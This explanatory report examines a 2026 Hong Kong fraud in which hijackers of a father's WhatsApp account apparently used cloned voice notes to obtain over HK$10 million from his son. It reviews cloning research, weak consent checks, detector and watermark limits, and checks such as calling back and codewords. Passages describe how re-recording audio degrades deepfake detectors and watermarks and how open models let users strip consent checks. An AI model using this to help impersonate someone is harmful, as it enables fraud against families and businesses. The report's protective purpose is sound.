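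Background noise used to make voices much harder to copy. In *Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (2025), the similarity of VALL-E's output to the original voice fell from 0.61 to 0.51 as the sample got noisier, while a newer model's fell only from 0.88 to 0.85. Xiang and colleagues trained their system on samples with many kinds of disturbance, including added noise, echo, packet loss and a hand over the microphone. On real samples that were noisy, echoing or telephone-like, its error rate stayed below 2 per cent, although the telephone-like ones still gave poorer sound.

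Other people's voices are a bigger problem. Every model Jin and colleagues tested did worse as a second speaker in the sample grew louder. Cleaning the sample only partly helps. *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026) found that it improved the sound but made the clone less like the speaker. A little background sound can even help a fraudster. VALL-E reproduced the echo in its samples, so a clone made from a voice note could sound as if it came from the same room.

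**Accent.** A model best copies the kinds of speech that are most common in its training data. Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E performed worse on speakers with varied accents and attributed this to its audiobook training data. Jin and colleagues measured the most distortion with Indian-accented samples, but some of their accent groups had only one speaker, so the ranking may reflect individual voices rather than accents.

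VALL-E could carry over the emotion in a sample, so an angry recording gave an angry clone. Producing an emotion that the text calls for is harder. *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an emotion accuracy of only about 37 per cent in both English and Chinese. Jin and colleagues found that models matched the emotion of the text less well in scam scripts than in neutral sentences, although the scripts expressed urgency and fear more openly.

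Xiang and colleagues' system takes written instructions about emotion, speed and volume, and scored about 80 out of 100 for following them. However, the scores came from an AI model whose judgments matched those of human judges in only 70 per cent of the simpler cases. In any case, a father calmly asking for money for a friend is easier to imitate with a cloned voice than a sobbing kidnap victim.

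### Why a voice note is easier to fake than a call

An impostor can spend an hour preparing a ten-second voice note, whereas on a live call he has to answer unexpected questions within a second or two, and the other person hears every mistake.

A fraudster can also throw away failed attempts. Cloning systems usually involve some chance, so the same text and voice sample give a different result each time. When Wang and colleagues ran VALL-E twice on one sentence, one version was faster than the other. With another sentence, only one version stressed the word "must". The fraudster needs only one good version, but the published scores are averages that include the bad ones, so they understate what a patient person can achieve.

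Short messages avoid another weakness. A request for HK$1 million takes only a few seconds to say, and all the models in Jin and colleagues' test made more errors with long texts. Xiang and colleagues' system had an error rate of about 0.3 per cent on Chinese passages of two to two and a half minutes, but 5.6 per cent on slightly longer ones.

Phone audio probably also helps a cloned voice pass as real. Jin and colleagues passed clones through common compression formats and a simulated telephone line, and both removed acoustic detail. They did not test whether this hid flaws from listeners, but it plausibly does, because people expect a voice on a phone to sound a little dull or distorted. Real voice notes lose detail in the same way, so poor sound is no reason for suspicion.

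Voice cloning is now fast enough for live calls. ZONOS3-Mini starts producing speech in less than 0.8 seconds on a smartphone and in under a tenth of a second on a data-centre chip. Holding the conversation is still difficult, because the impostor has to know what the real person would know and cannot redo a reply.

### Consent checks and their limits

Companies that sell voice cloning can ask for proof that the speaker agrees. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, assessed six of them. Four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, according to its announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*

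The testers used existing recordings of a colleague, as a fraudster with stolen voice notes would. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript required a recorded statement of consent, but Consumer Reports thought this was easy to bypass. Resemble AI's safeguards were also somewhat better, but not reliable. The companies may have changed their checks since then.

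A tick-box does not stop anyone who is willing to lie, though it may help to assign blame afterwards. Consumer Reports recommended that companies require a unique spoken statement for each voice, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). This is a much better check, because the father's old voice notes would not contain a sentence the company had just made up. The company would still have to notice if the statement itself was synthetic.

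People who use openly released models can avoid such checks. A commercial service runs the model on its own computers and can refuse a customer. When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download them and run the model privately. The developers can forbid impersonation in the licence, but they do not see what users do. A user can remove a consent check built into the software, and the developers cannot recall copies already downloaded.

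Open models can copy a voice at least as well as some commercial services. Clark and colleagues released their models, as did Shen and colleagues. In Shen and colleagues' Cantonese comparison, the open FireRedTTS3 scored 83.9 for similarity, while the commercial services MiniMax and ElevenLabs scored 77.8 and 67.0. A fraudster in Hong Kong would therefore have had little reason to use a service that asked for consent. Stricter checks would mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to run a model themselves.

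Speakers can also try to protect their recordings by adding faint noise that disrupts cloning. Jin and colleagues found that the best methods made clones worse for most models, and that ordinary noise-removal software restored only part of the clones' quality. But the father would have had to treat every voice note before sending it, and one unprotected recording could have been enough to clone his voice.

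## Whether this voice was AI-generated, and how well anyone can tell

The fraudsters probably used AI to make the father's voice notes. The police came to suspect this, and voice cloning fits the known requests better than the main alternatives, that the fraudsters reused old recordings of the father or that one of them imitated him. But nobody has published proof, and the son could not have told by listening whether the voice was AI-generated.

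### What the police said in August

On 31 August 2026, a month after the first post, the police discussed the case again at a briefing on hijacked accounts. They did not name the victim, but the father's hijacked account and the loss of over HK$10 million leave little doubt that he is the same man. The Hong Kong Commercial Daily's *首7月通訊軟件騙案倍增至2020宗 大部分案件涉及WhatsApp* (2026) reports that the police suspected the fraudsters of generating the voice notes with deepfake technology, AI that imitates a real person's voice or face. In July the police had mentioned AI only in a general warning, without linking it to this victim.

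Other newsrooms left out "suspected" when they covered the briefing. The Standard described "a deepfake voice message", and TVB News' *Authorities work with Meta on scam prevention* (2026) referred to "highly realistic AI-generated voice messages". The Commercial Daily's wording is probably closest to what the officers said, since a journalist shortening a story is more likely to drop "suspected" than to add it. If so, the police had only gone from saying "may" to saying "suspected".

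It is unclear why the officers changed their position. By then they could have read the chat on the son's phone and asked the father whether he had ever recorded such messages. They may also have reasoned, as any outsider would, from the fact that the voice sounded like the father's but he had not sent the messages. None of the reports mentions a forensic examination of the audio. The officers' suspicion deserves more weight than a headline because they had access to the people involved, but they did not explain the basis for it.

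The Commercial Daily reported from the briefing that the son also had business dealings with his father. The father's old voice notes may therefore have included some about payments.

### The daughter's old voice notes

Fraudsters in Hong Kong had already used a relative's real voice in a WhatsApp scam, without AI. The Standard reported the case after police warned of a new tactic.

A parent clicked a phishing link in a fake WhatsApp message and entered a code supplied by the scammer, who then had access to the parent's account. The scammer copied old voice notes from the parent's daughter and deleted her whole chat with the parent. He then created a new contact with the daughter's profile picture and nickname. He used it to write that she urgently needed HK$200,000, and sent her own old recordings to make the request convincing.

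The parent believed it and began to arrange the transfer. A bank employee suggested calling the daughter first. The parent realised only then that someone had hijacked the account, and the bank helped stop the payment.

The police gave the warning on a Monday, and The Standard's report was online by Friday, 22 May 2026, so the warning came on 18 May at the latest, over two months before the police disclosed the father's case. It could be much older. The police had received just over 40 reports of WhatsApp hijacking in the week before the warning. Their figures average about 42 a week for the last five months of 2025 and 66 a week for January to July 2026. This is weak evidence that the warning dates from late 2025, though a quiet week in the spring would fit too.

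The scammer had hijacked the parent's own account, so he could remove the chat with the real daughter. He did this so that the parent would not see two chats with her, and it also removed the evidence that the recordings were old. Fraudsters in Singapore prepared a victim's phone in a similar way in October 2026, apparently without using a voice. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *名字头像聊天记录全对 “老板”催转2万元员工差点借钱垫付* (2026), an employee nearly followed instructions from her "boss" to handle a S$20,000 transfer. The name, picture and chat history all looked right. The impostor's urgency made her suspicious, and she found that the number was not her boss's and that someone had archived and cleared her real chat with him.

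The fraudsters in the father's case had hijacked his WhatsApp account, so their messages arrived in his existing chat with his son. But as far as is known, they had no access to the son's phone and could not delete the chat history on it. If they had reused a voice note that the father once sent him, the son could have scrolled up and found the original.

### How well each explanation fits

Much depends on whether the fraudsters spoke the sums of money or typed them. The Hong Kong China News Agency wrote that they sent a voice note claiming an urgent need for HK$1 million. Wen Wei Po wrote more loosely that the fraudsters made the claim and that the son believed it because the voice note sounded so much like his father. On that reading, they could have typed the request and used the voice only to support it, as in the daughter's case. The agency's reading is more natural, but both outlets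 were paraphrasing the same police post.

Replayed recordings of the father would fully explain the likeness, since the voice and the way of speaking would be his own. But if the voice note named the sum and the friend, the fraudsters would have needed an old recording in which he asked for exactly that, and then another for HK$2 million. Father and son did business together, and the father may have asked for transfers before, but finding two requests that fit the same story would still have taken a lot of luck.

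If the fraudsters typed the sums, the voice notes could be much less specific. "Can you help me with this today?" would suit almost any request, and many fathers have recorded something like it. Fraudsters could also cut up old recordings and join the pieces, though the edits tend to leave odd jumps in pitch or background sound. WhatsApp labels forwarded messages, but a fraudster can avoid the label by playing a recording aloud while recording a new voice note.

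**A human mimic** could name any sum and invent a new pretext for each payment. The likeness is harder to explain, because the son knew his father's voice well and found this one extremely similar. The setting would have helped the mimic, since the messages came from the father's real account and the son had no reason to compare the voice with anything. The Commercial Daily reported that hijackers generally read the owner's chats before they choose a target. A mimic who had listened to enough voice notes could have picked up the father's phrases, which may matter as much to a relative as the sound.

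Voice cloning fits both the likeness and the specific requests, since the software can speak any sentence the fraudsters type. Voice conversion would fit too, and would count as AI-generated for most purposes even though one of the fraudsters had spoken the words.

At the August briefing, the police warned people against posting too much personal material on social media, where scammers can collect voices as well as pictures. Scammers without access to the father's old chats might still have found a recording of him there. But replaying a public clip would have been nearly useless, because the father would have been talking about something else.

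The later payments provide little evidence of how the voice was produced, because hijackers often obtain large, specific sums by text alone. In another case from the briefing, hijackers read that a victim was buying a flat, posed as his estate agent and his lawyer, and took a deposit of about HK$1.17 million. The Standard also mentioned no use of voice in the case of the financial manager who lost HK$12.2 million. After the son had paid once, typed messages might have been enough for him too. The fraudsters may therefore have needed only one or two good recordings, which makes replay and mimicry somewhat more plausible than if every request had come by voice.

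Overall, cloning is much the likeliest explanation if the recordings named the sums. If the fraudsters typed them, replayed recordings are a serious rival.

### What the recordings could settle

The son's phone may still hold the voice notes. An examiner could start by comparing them with every genuine recording of the father the family can find. Nobody says a sentence twice with exactly the same timing and pitch, so a close match in the fine detail would prove that the fraudsters had replayed a recording, even after WhatsApp had compressed the sound again. Finding no match would prove less, because the fraudsters might have used a recording the family no longer has. The father could also say whether he ever asked for HK$1 million for a friend.

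To test for a mimic, an examiner can make a forensic voice comparison. The usual result is a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{p(\text{the observed similarities} \mid \text{the father spoke})}{p(\text{the observed similarities} \mid \text{someone else spoke})}$$

A ratio of 1,000 means that the similarities are a thousand times more probable if the father was speaking. A ratio well below 1 would point to a mimic or a poor clone. A high ratio would not rule out a good clone, because cloning systems are built to reproduce the features this comparison measures.

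Telling a clone from a replay therefore requires either a matching old recording or traces of synthesis in the audio. The fraudsters' devices would be better evidence than either. Finding the father's voice notes and several failed versions of the same request on a computer would almost settle that the voice was cloned. The police may never have had such a device to examine.

### How well listeners can tell

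A voice can sound like a particular person without sounding human, so a poor clone may be recognisable as someone's father and still sound mechanical. A computer voice can also sound entirely human while resembling nobody. The son reported only on the likeness, and nothing indicates that he considered whether the recording was real.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) gave listeners two tasks in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*. In one task, listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said it was the same person about 80 per cent of the time. In the other task, they heard a single clip and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified AI-generated voices about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

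Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic*, played listeners 80 voices, half human and half AI-generated. Some of the AI voices were clones of real people, and the rest had no human original. Listeners judged 62 per cent of the real voices to be human, against 58 per cent of the clones and 41 per cent of the voices without an original. The gap between real voices and clones was too small to be statistically reliable.

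Listeners called 42 per cent of clones artificial, but also 38 per cent of real voices, so a listener's judgement is almost worthless as evidence. If half of all recordings were clones, a listener who called one artificial would be right about 52 or 53 per cent of the time. A judgement that a voice is real is about as unreliable, so the son's belief that the recordings were genuine is hardly evidence that they were.

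Detection was easier with older systems. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), Mai and colleagues played English or Mandarin clips to 529 people, who spotted the fakes 73 per cent of the time. They did about as well in both languages, and hearing examples of fake speech beforehand helped only slightly. The Mandarin result gives some reason to expect a similar detection rate in Cantonese, another tonal language, if the software handles Cantonese well.

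All these listeners heard strangers, whereas the son was judging his father's voice. Familiarity probably helps. *Highly Accurate and Robust Identity Perception From Personally Familiar Voices* (Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan, 2022) reports that people recognised their romantic partner's voice much better than a voice they had learned in the laboratory, even when the sound was altered. They were also more cautious about accepting a clip as their partner's voice. A son might therefore reject a mediocre clone that would satisfy a stranger. The experiment did not use clones, though, and fraudsters can learn some of what a relative listens for, such as rhythm and favourite phrases, from a chat.

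Unlike the son, people in these experiments know that some clips are fake and only have to decide which. He was at a disadvantage because he was dealing with what looked like an urgent request in a familiar chat. A test in which relatives receive unannounced clones among their ordinary messages would be much closer to his situation, but it would be hard to run ethically.

### How detectors work

A detector usually begins with a large speech model that has learned general patterns of sound from many hours of recordings. This model turns a clip into numbers. A smaller network, trained on clips labelled real or synthetic, turns those numbers into a score. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold and treats every clip that scores above it as fake.

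A detection network learns whatever separates real clips from fake ones in its training data, which may have little to do with synthesis. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports that the real clips in a widely used test collection tended to have longer silences at the start and end. A model given only the length of the opening silence could sort the clips with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but a fraudster could defeat such a detector by adding silence to the start of a fake clip.

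Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate. A low threshold flags many real clips, and a high one lets many fakes through. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold $\theta^*$ where the two rates are the same:

$$\text{EER} = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{real}, \theta^*) = P(\text{not flagged} \mid \text{fake}, \theta^*)$$

Suppose a detector scores five real clips at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and five fakes at 0.45, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags one real clip and misses one fake. Both error rates are one in five, so the equal error rate is 20 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would clear all the real clips but miss two fakes.

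This measure slightly overstates how well a detector would work in practice, because researchers set the threshold after seeing the correct answers. Someone checking a new voice note has to set it beforehand. If a new generator's fakes score lower, the old threshold may miss most of them.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

Detectors do much worse on unfamiliar material, so a good score on an old test is little guide to how well they will detect newer fakes. A model called AASIST had an equal error rate of 0.83 per cent on the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech. In the much harder *ASVspoof 5* (2024), which used different speakers, newer attacks and compressed audio, the organisers' version of AASIST had a rate of 29 per cent. The best team limited to the official training data reached 8.6 per cent, and the best team allowed to use other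 data and models reached 2.6 per cent, so good detection was possible even on the harder test.

Detectors do even worse on material from the internet. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected 56.5 hours of audio that people had encountered online in 2024. They measured how reliably detectors gave a fake a higher score than a real clip, and the leading open-source audio detectors did 48 per cent worse than in earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better but remained less accurate than human forensic analysts.

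A fraudster would most likely get a cloned voice into WhatsApp by playing it through a loudspeaker and recording it as an ordinary voice note, which also makes the clone harder to detect. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested re-recorded audio using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7 to 18.2 per cent, and retraining it with simulated room echo brought the rate down only to 11 per cent. WhatsApp also compresses the recording, which removes more detail.

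These results also don't include an error rate for Cantonese voice notes. ASVspoof 5 used English speech, the loudspeaker experiment used six languages but not Cantonese, and *Deepfake-Eval-2024* mixed 52 languages. An examiner in Hong Kong would first have to test a detector on real and cloned Cantonese speech that had passed through WhatsApp, preferably including recordings of the father.

A detector of synthetic speech would also have missed the fraud against the daughter's parent. The daughter's recordings were real, so the correct result would have been "real", which the parent might have taken as a reason to pay.

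### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Let $p$ be the share of voice notes that are fake, $m$ the share of fakes the detector misses and $f$ the share of real ones it flags. The probability that a flagged voice note is fake is

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose people send a million voice notes and 100 of them are fake. A detector that misclassifies 4.7 per cent of both fake and genuine notes would catch about 95 of the fakes, but it would also flag about 47,000 genuine notes. About 99.8 per cent of its alarms would be false, and users would soon ignore them.

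A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more fakes. If the detector flagged only one real message in a thousand and caught half the fakes, it would give about 50 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Checking only messages that ask for money would help more. If one in 100 of those were fake, the original detector would be wrong in about five of every six alarms. That might be tolerable if an alarm only prompted the user to phone the sender.

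A detector that would be useless for screening a city's messages could still considerably strengthen the police's suspicion of cloning in an investigation like this one, because they already know that the father did not send the messages. If they initially thought cloning as likely as all other explanations combined, a positive result from a detector with a 4.7 per cent error rate would raise the probability of cloning to about 95 per cent. With the 18.2 per cent error rate for re-recorded audio, the probability would rise to about 82 per cent. Neither result would be enough to settle the matter alone.

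### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint pattern that a voice generator adds to its output. Listeners cannot hear it, but matching software can find it. San Roman and colleagues (2024) describe one such system, Meta's AudioSeal, in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. They trained two networks together, one to hide the pattern and the other to find it after the sound had been edited or compressed. The detecting network can mark which parts of a recording carry the pattern, so it could expose a synthetic sentence inside a real message. The pattern can also hold a 16-bit code, with 65,536 possible values, to identify the version of the generator.

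A watermark in the father's voice notes would be far stronger evidence than a detector's score. A detector estimates whether speech resembles other synthetic speech, whereas a watermark should be present only if someone added it. If the watermark belonged to a commercial service, the police could ask the company which customer generated the recording.

Finding no watermark in the voice notes would be almost no help in deciding whether they were AI-generated. Replayed recordings and a mimic's voice have no watermark, but neither does speech from a generator that doesn't add one. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually delete the step that adds the watermark, so a careful fraudster could easily have avoided leaving one.

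A fraudster can also damage a watermark after the audio is generated. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarking systems against 22 kinds of interference in *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, including re-recording and processing by other AI models. None survived all 22. A fraudster who played a cloned voice into a phone to record an ordinary voice note might weaken its watermark without knowing it was there.

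## Why the requests were believed and which checks stop them

The requests came from the father's real account, in a voice the son thought he knew, and the son had little reason to question the purpose of the first one. Other victims in Hong Kong have sent similar sums after typed messages alone, so the account probably mattered more than the voice. An ordinary phone call to the father before the first transfer would very likely have exposed the fraud. A codeword or a personal question would have been less reliable, because the hijackers may have been able to read the family's chats.

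### What made the requests persuasive

The police gave only one reason for the son's belief, the likeness of the voice. Anything else about his thinking is inferred from the order of events and from research on other people.

*We will make you like our research*, which presents a scale for measuring how easily people are persuaded, describes two ways of dividing a fraud into stages. The first has three stages: the victim finds the scheme plausible, responds to the fraudster, and loses money. The second has four: the fraudster excites the victim about a large gain, develops a relationship, takes the money, and repeats the fraud on the same person. The hijackers could skip the first two of these four stages because, as far as the police reported, they promised the son nothing, and the father had already built the relationship himself. They needed one plausible request to start, and repeat requests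 brought in most of the money.

The messages came from the right number and continued a genuine chat history, so the son had none of the clues that a copied account gives a careful reader. After the fake work group of October 2026, police pointed out that the members' phone numbers could not match those in the real group and that the fraudsters could not copy the times of old messages, Sing Tao reported.

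An experiment suggests that a trusted setting can make up for a poor synthetic voice. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), researchers held interviews in which one interviewer spoke in a fairly low-quality synthetic voice. They told some participants that this interviewer had a cold, but did not tell four others. Nobody showed any suspicion during the interviews. One participant said afterwards that the voice had seemed "pretty weird", but reported trusting the interviewers and carrying on. The researchers concluded that the setting and the presence of a human probably mattered more than knowing the speaker's voice. The study was small, and people have less reason to be careful in an interview than when someone asks them for HK$1 million.

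A familiar voice probably lowers people's defences, as a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion told Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*. In a British survey by the security company McAfee, 44 per cent said they would reply to a voicemail or voice note that seemed to come from a friend or loved one who needed money. But they would not necessarily pay, and some might reply to check whether the message was real.

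The purpose also has to suit the relationship. A father might well ask his son to help with a payment to a friend, particularly since the two did business together. The Standard's *Watch out 28 Hongkongers lose 650k in new WhatsApp scam wave* describes a scammer who posed as a landlord and offered a tenant HK$3,000 off the rent for paying three months in advance. The tenant lost over HK$40,000. In a January 2026 case reported by The Standard (2026), an employee who handled a trading firm's remittances had just made a genuine transfer of US$5 million when he received messages that appeared to come from his boss's account, so another payment probably seemed routine.

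The first voice note described the need as urgent. Research cited in the paper on the persuasion scale has repeatedly linked impulsiveness and poor self-control, whether lasting or temporary, to falling for scams. Strong emotion can even override what a person knows. The South China Morning Post's *Fraudsters hit the jackpot* describes an old man who knew he had no children but sent money to a "son" on the phone because the caller's fear had frightened him too. The request in the 2026 case was apparently much calmer, with no claim of an arrest or kidnapping, so its urgency may only have discouraged the victim from waiting until he next saw his father.

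A calm request also avoids some standard warning signs. TechRadar lists three from Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer who campaigns against scams: time pressure, a demand for funds that are hard to trace, and control over whom the victim can speak to. Only time pressure clearly fits this case. The son paid by bank transfer, and the police did not mention any instruction to keep quiet.

After the first payment, the fraudsters knew the son could find HK$1 million and would send it without checking. He may have found the second request easier to believe because nothing had visibly gone wrong with the first. To doubt it, he would also have had to consider that he might already have lost HK$1 million. This is a guess about his thinking, but it would help explain why repeat requests work.

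Fraudsters can also expose themselves by asking for more money. The trading firm's employee made eight transfers totalling HK$8 million and asked his boss about them only when the fraudsters demanded another HK$20 million. According to Scam.sg's *Scam Prevention*, a finance director in Singapore who had paid US$499,000 in March 2025 realised it was a scam when the scammers requested another US$1.4 million. The father's impersonators only doubled the sum in their second request, and they may have avoided larger increases in later requests too.

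Interviews with victims cannot easily show which of these elements matters most. *Mental States* draws on 18 interviews and separates victims' own characteristics, such as personality, experience and motives, from the biased thinking and emotional imbalance that fraudsters reinforced. But interviews with victims leave out anyone who had the same traits and feelings and did not pay.

### Cases with and without a voice

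In the largest Hong Kong case involving voice notes, a merchant was negotiating on WhatsApp to buy cryptocurrency-mining equipment from what seemed to be a mainland Chinese company. *Hongkongers lose HK$200 million to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used* (Lo, 2025) reported that scammers used AI to mimic the voice of the company's finance manager. The merchant sent them about HK$145 million in USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar. This may be the mining-machine case in the police slides, since the goods, the finance manager and the cryptocurrency wallet match. If so, the merchant had probably dealt with the real manager before the hijackers took over the conversation.

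The Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026) describes a fraud that began with a live WhatsApp call on 9 April 2026. A scammer posing as the chairman of a firm's headquarters told the chief executive of its Singapore company to take charge of an acquisition. The company sent US$36.3 million (over HK$280 million) between 13 and 17 April. The police did not mention AI or say whether the chief executive knew the chairman's voice.

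| Victim | Person imitated | Voice | Sum | Transfers | How the fraud came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son, disclosed July 2026 | His father | Voice notes | Over HK$10 million | Several; seven according to Frank on Fraud | Police contacted him |
| Merchant, reported 2025 | A company's finance manager | Voice notes | About HK$145 million | Three | The merchant realised later; details not public |
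| Finance manager, 2026 | His supervisor | None mentioned | HK$12.2 million | Not public | Not public |
| Trading firm employee, January 2026 | His boss | None mentioned | HK$8 million | Eight | He asked his boss in person |
| Virtual-currency company, October 2026 | A client and the rest of a work group | None mentioned | Over HK$4 million | Not public | An employee phoned the client |
| Singapore chief executive, April 2026 | The chairman of the firm's headquarters | Live WhatsApp call | US$36.3 million | Not public | He asked the real chairman |

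Fraudsters apparently do not need a voice to obtain millions, or to make one person pay repeatedly. The reports on the three cases without a voice may have failed to mention one, but Lo specifically mentions text messages in an older case. A scammer who had hijacked a woman's WhatsApp account persuaded her younger brother to buy points cards for online games, supposedly to resell at a profit. He made more than 50 payments in four hours and lost HK$430,000.

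These cases cannot show how much a voice improves a fraudster's chances, because they leave out the attempts that failed. Suppose 10 of every 100 successful hijacking frauds involved a voice. If fraudsters had used a voice in only 5 of every 100 attempts, those attempts would have succeeded about twice as often as the others. If they had used a voice in 20 of every 100, those attempts would have succeeded less than half as often as the others. Nobody has published the number of attempts of either kind. The losses in the table are also unusually large. Most hijacking victims in 2026 lost between a few thousand and tens of thousands of Hong Kong dollars, according to RTHK.

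However, the largest losses to typed messages came from people handling money at work. Typed requests to relatives brought in much less, such as the HK$430,000 from the brother and HK$130,000 from a woman who thought she was giving her husband an emergency fund. A voice may therefore matter more when someone asks a relative for an unusually large sum. But companies also have more money than most families, which could explain the same pattern. The son also does not fit neatly into either group, because he did business with his father.

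In three of the six cases, someone exposed the fraud by speaking to the person being impersonated, but only after the money had gone. These victims could have checked at the start but saw no reason to. A fixed rule for checking requests involving money is therefore more useful than checking only when suspicious. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that people should treat everything they see or hear as potentially fake until verified. That would be exhausting in an ordinary family chat, but it is reasonable before a large transfer.

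### Calling back

Following the police advice to phone before paying would have required the son to call his father on a number he already had, and his father to answer.

He should also have used an ordinary phone call, because a WhatsApp call would have gone to the hijackers' phone if they had re-registered the account. In the fake-group case, the hijackers had blocked the real members on WhatsApp, but the employee could still phone the client.

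A call-back check requires the person asked for money to make the call. The Singapore chief executive had spoken to the supposed chairman, but on a call the scammer made. He could have rung the real chairman in the four days between that call and the first transfer. The US National Cybersecurity Alliance warns on its website, Stay Safe Online, that hackers can fake a phone number. It advises people to hang up and call back on the number they have stored, even if the caller begs them not to.

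It also suggests asking for a video call, because a scammer is less likely to have both a fake video and a cloned voice. This may work against a poorly prepared scammer, but it is risky advice for large payments. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) describes an employee who received video conference calls from people posing as senior officers of the company. The company lost the money in 15 transfers before police received a report. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes how scammers first contacted the finance director in Singapore on WhatsApp, then used deepfakes to impersonate the chief executive and others in a video meeting. The fraudsters controlled the meeting in both cases, so seeing more faces was not an independent check.

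Even a stored number can be wrong if a scammer has had access to the victim's account. In the case of the daughter's old voice notes, the scammer created a false contact under her name. Criminals can also take over a phone number, for example by persuading a mobile operator to move it to a new SIM card. Nothing in the police account suggests that either happened in the HK$10 million case.

A more ordinary problem is that nobody answers. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at a residential facility in the north-eastern United States. Many already contacted relatives to check suspicious messages, but some said this would help only if they got through at once. The safe response is to wait, which is easier when a father wants to pay a friend than when a grandchild seems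 to be in danger.

Some people may also feel that checking is rude. In *Hello, It's Me*, some participants thought it would be uncomfortable or wrong to comment on the interviewer's strange voice. A phone call avoids this problem. The son could have rung to confirm the account number without accusing his father of being an impostor, and his father would have asked what he was talking about.

### Family codewords

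A codeword is a secret word or phrase that relatives agree on in advance and ask for when they are unsure who is speaking. Arshad's article recommends one for every family, and Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* gives similar advice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, adds that asking for the word gives people a minute to think.

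Codewords are most useful in a live call from an unfamiliar number, when a supposed relative says he has lost his phone and needs help. The person who answers may have no other way to reach the real relative. A fraudster can clone the relative's voice but still has to know the word.

A codeword is a less certain check when an account has been hijacked. If the father or son had ever typed it in their chat, even to answer an earlier check, hijackers with a linked device might have found it. They could also have used the father's account to ask another relative for it, saying that he had forgotten, and the request would have seemed to come from someone entitled to know.

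The BBC calls inside jokes "a safe bet" for a codeword, in advice repeated by TechRadar, but they are a poor choice if the family also makes them on WhatsApp, where a scammer with access to the chats could read them. The EFF suggests that forgetful people write the codeword down, since a scammer is unlikely to break into their house to find it. This is sensible if they write it on paper rather than in a chat.

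There is little evidence on how people use codewords. Many participants in LaRubbio and colleagues' focus groups said they had already agreed on codewords with their families, so the idea is practical for at least some older people. But the participants all lived in one facility, and the researchers did not test whether they would remember the word or ask for it under pressure. In its survey, McAfee asked about replying to a request, not about remembering or asking for a codeword.

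LaRubbio and colleagues also point out that codewords and personal questions help only if the person recognises that a call is suspicious. The son apparently never became suspicious, so he might not have asked for a codeword even if the family had one. A family could avoid this problem by requiring the word for every large request. If someone forgets it, WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's news site, recommends calling back on a stored number.

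Phoning, as the police advise, is therefore the better check on a request made in a chat. It needs no preparation, and hijackers cannot defeat it by reading old messages. The father also learns from the call that someone may be using his account, so he can log out the stranger's device and warn other relatives. A codeword is still worth having for emergencies when the family cannot reach the person by phone, provided they agree on it face to face and never type it in a chat.

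### Questions only the relative can answer

A personal question does not have to be agreed in advance. One woman in the focus groups got a call from someone claiming to be her grandson. She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

Her question worked because the caller knew little about the family. Hijackers with a linked device might find the names of all three grandsons in a few minutes, along with birthdays, pets and holiday plans. If the son had typed a question, they could have searched the chat before replying. A live call would have given them only a few seconds, but an impostor who had studied the chat beforehand might still have known the answer.

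The best questions concern something the two people never wrote about or posted online, such as a conversation at their last dinner. The son could also have asked about an event that never happened. His real father would have been puzzled, but an impostor who found nothing about it in the chat would have had to guess.

Neither kind of question is foolproof. A real father may have forgotten the dinner, and an impostor can say he is in a hurry and will explain later. The son should then refuse to pay until he has spoken to his father by phone, but he may accept the excuse if he believes he is writing to his father. Stay Safe Online recommends personal questions as a second check alongside a codeword, but against a hijacker they are better used as a reason to call than as a substitute for calling.

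### A second approver

A company can require two people to approve a large payment. This helps only if the second person checks the request independently. If $m_1$ is the share of frauds that the first person misses, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

Suppose two people must approve a payment, and each would miss 30 per cent of frauds alone. If they check independently, both will miss 9 per cent. If the second person always trusts the first, both will miss 30 per cent, the same as with one approver.

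In the Singapore fraud, the chief executive told his chief financial officer to arrange the funding, so at least two senior people were involved. The police did not say what the financial officer checked, but confirming the request with the chief executive would not have exposed the fraud, because he had given the instructions himself and believed the acquisition was real. To discover the fraud, one of them had to speak to the chairman.

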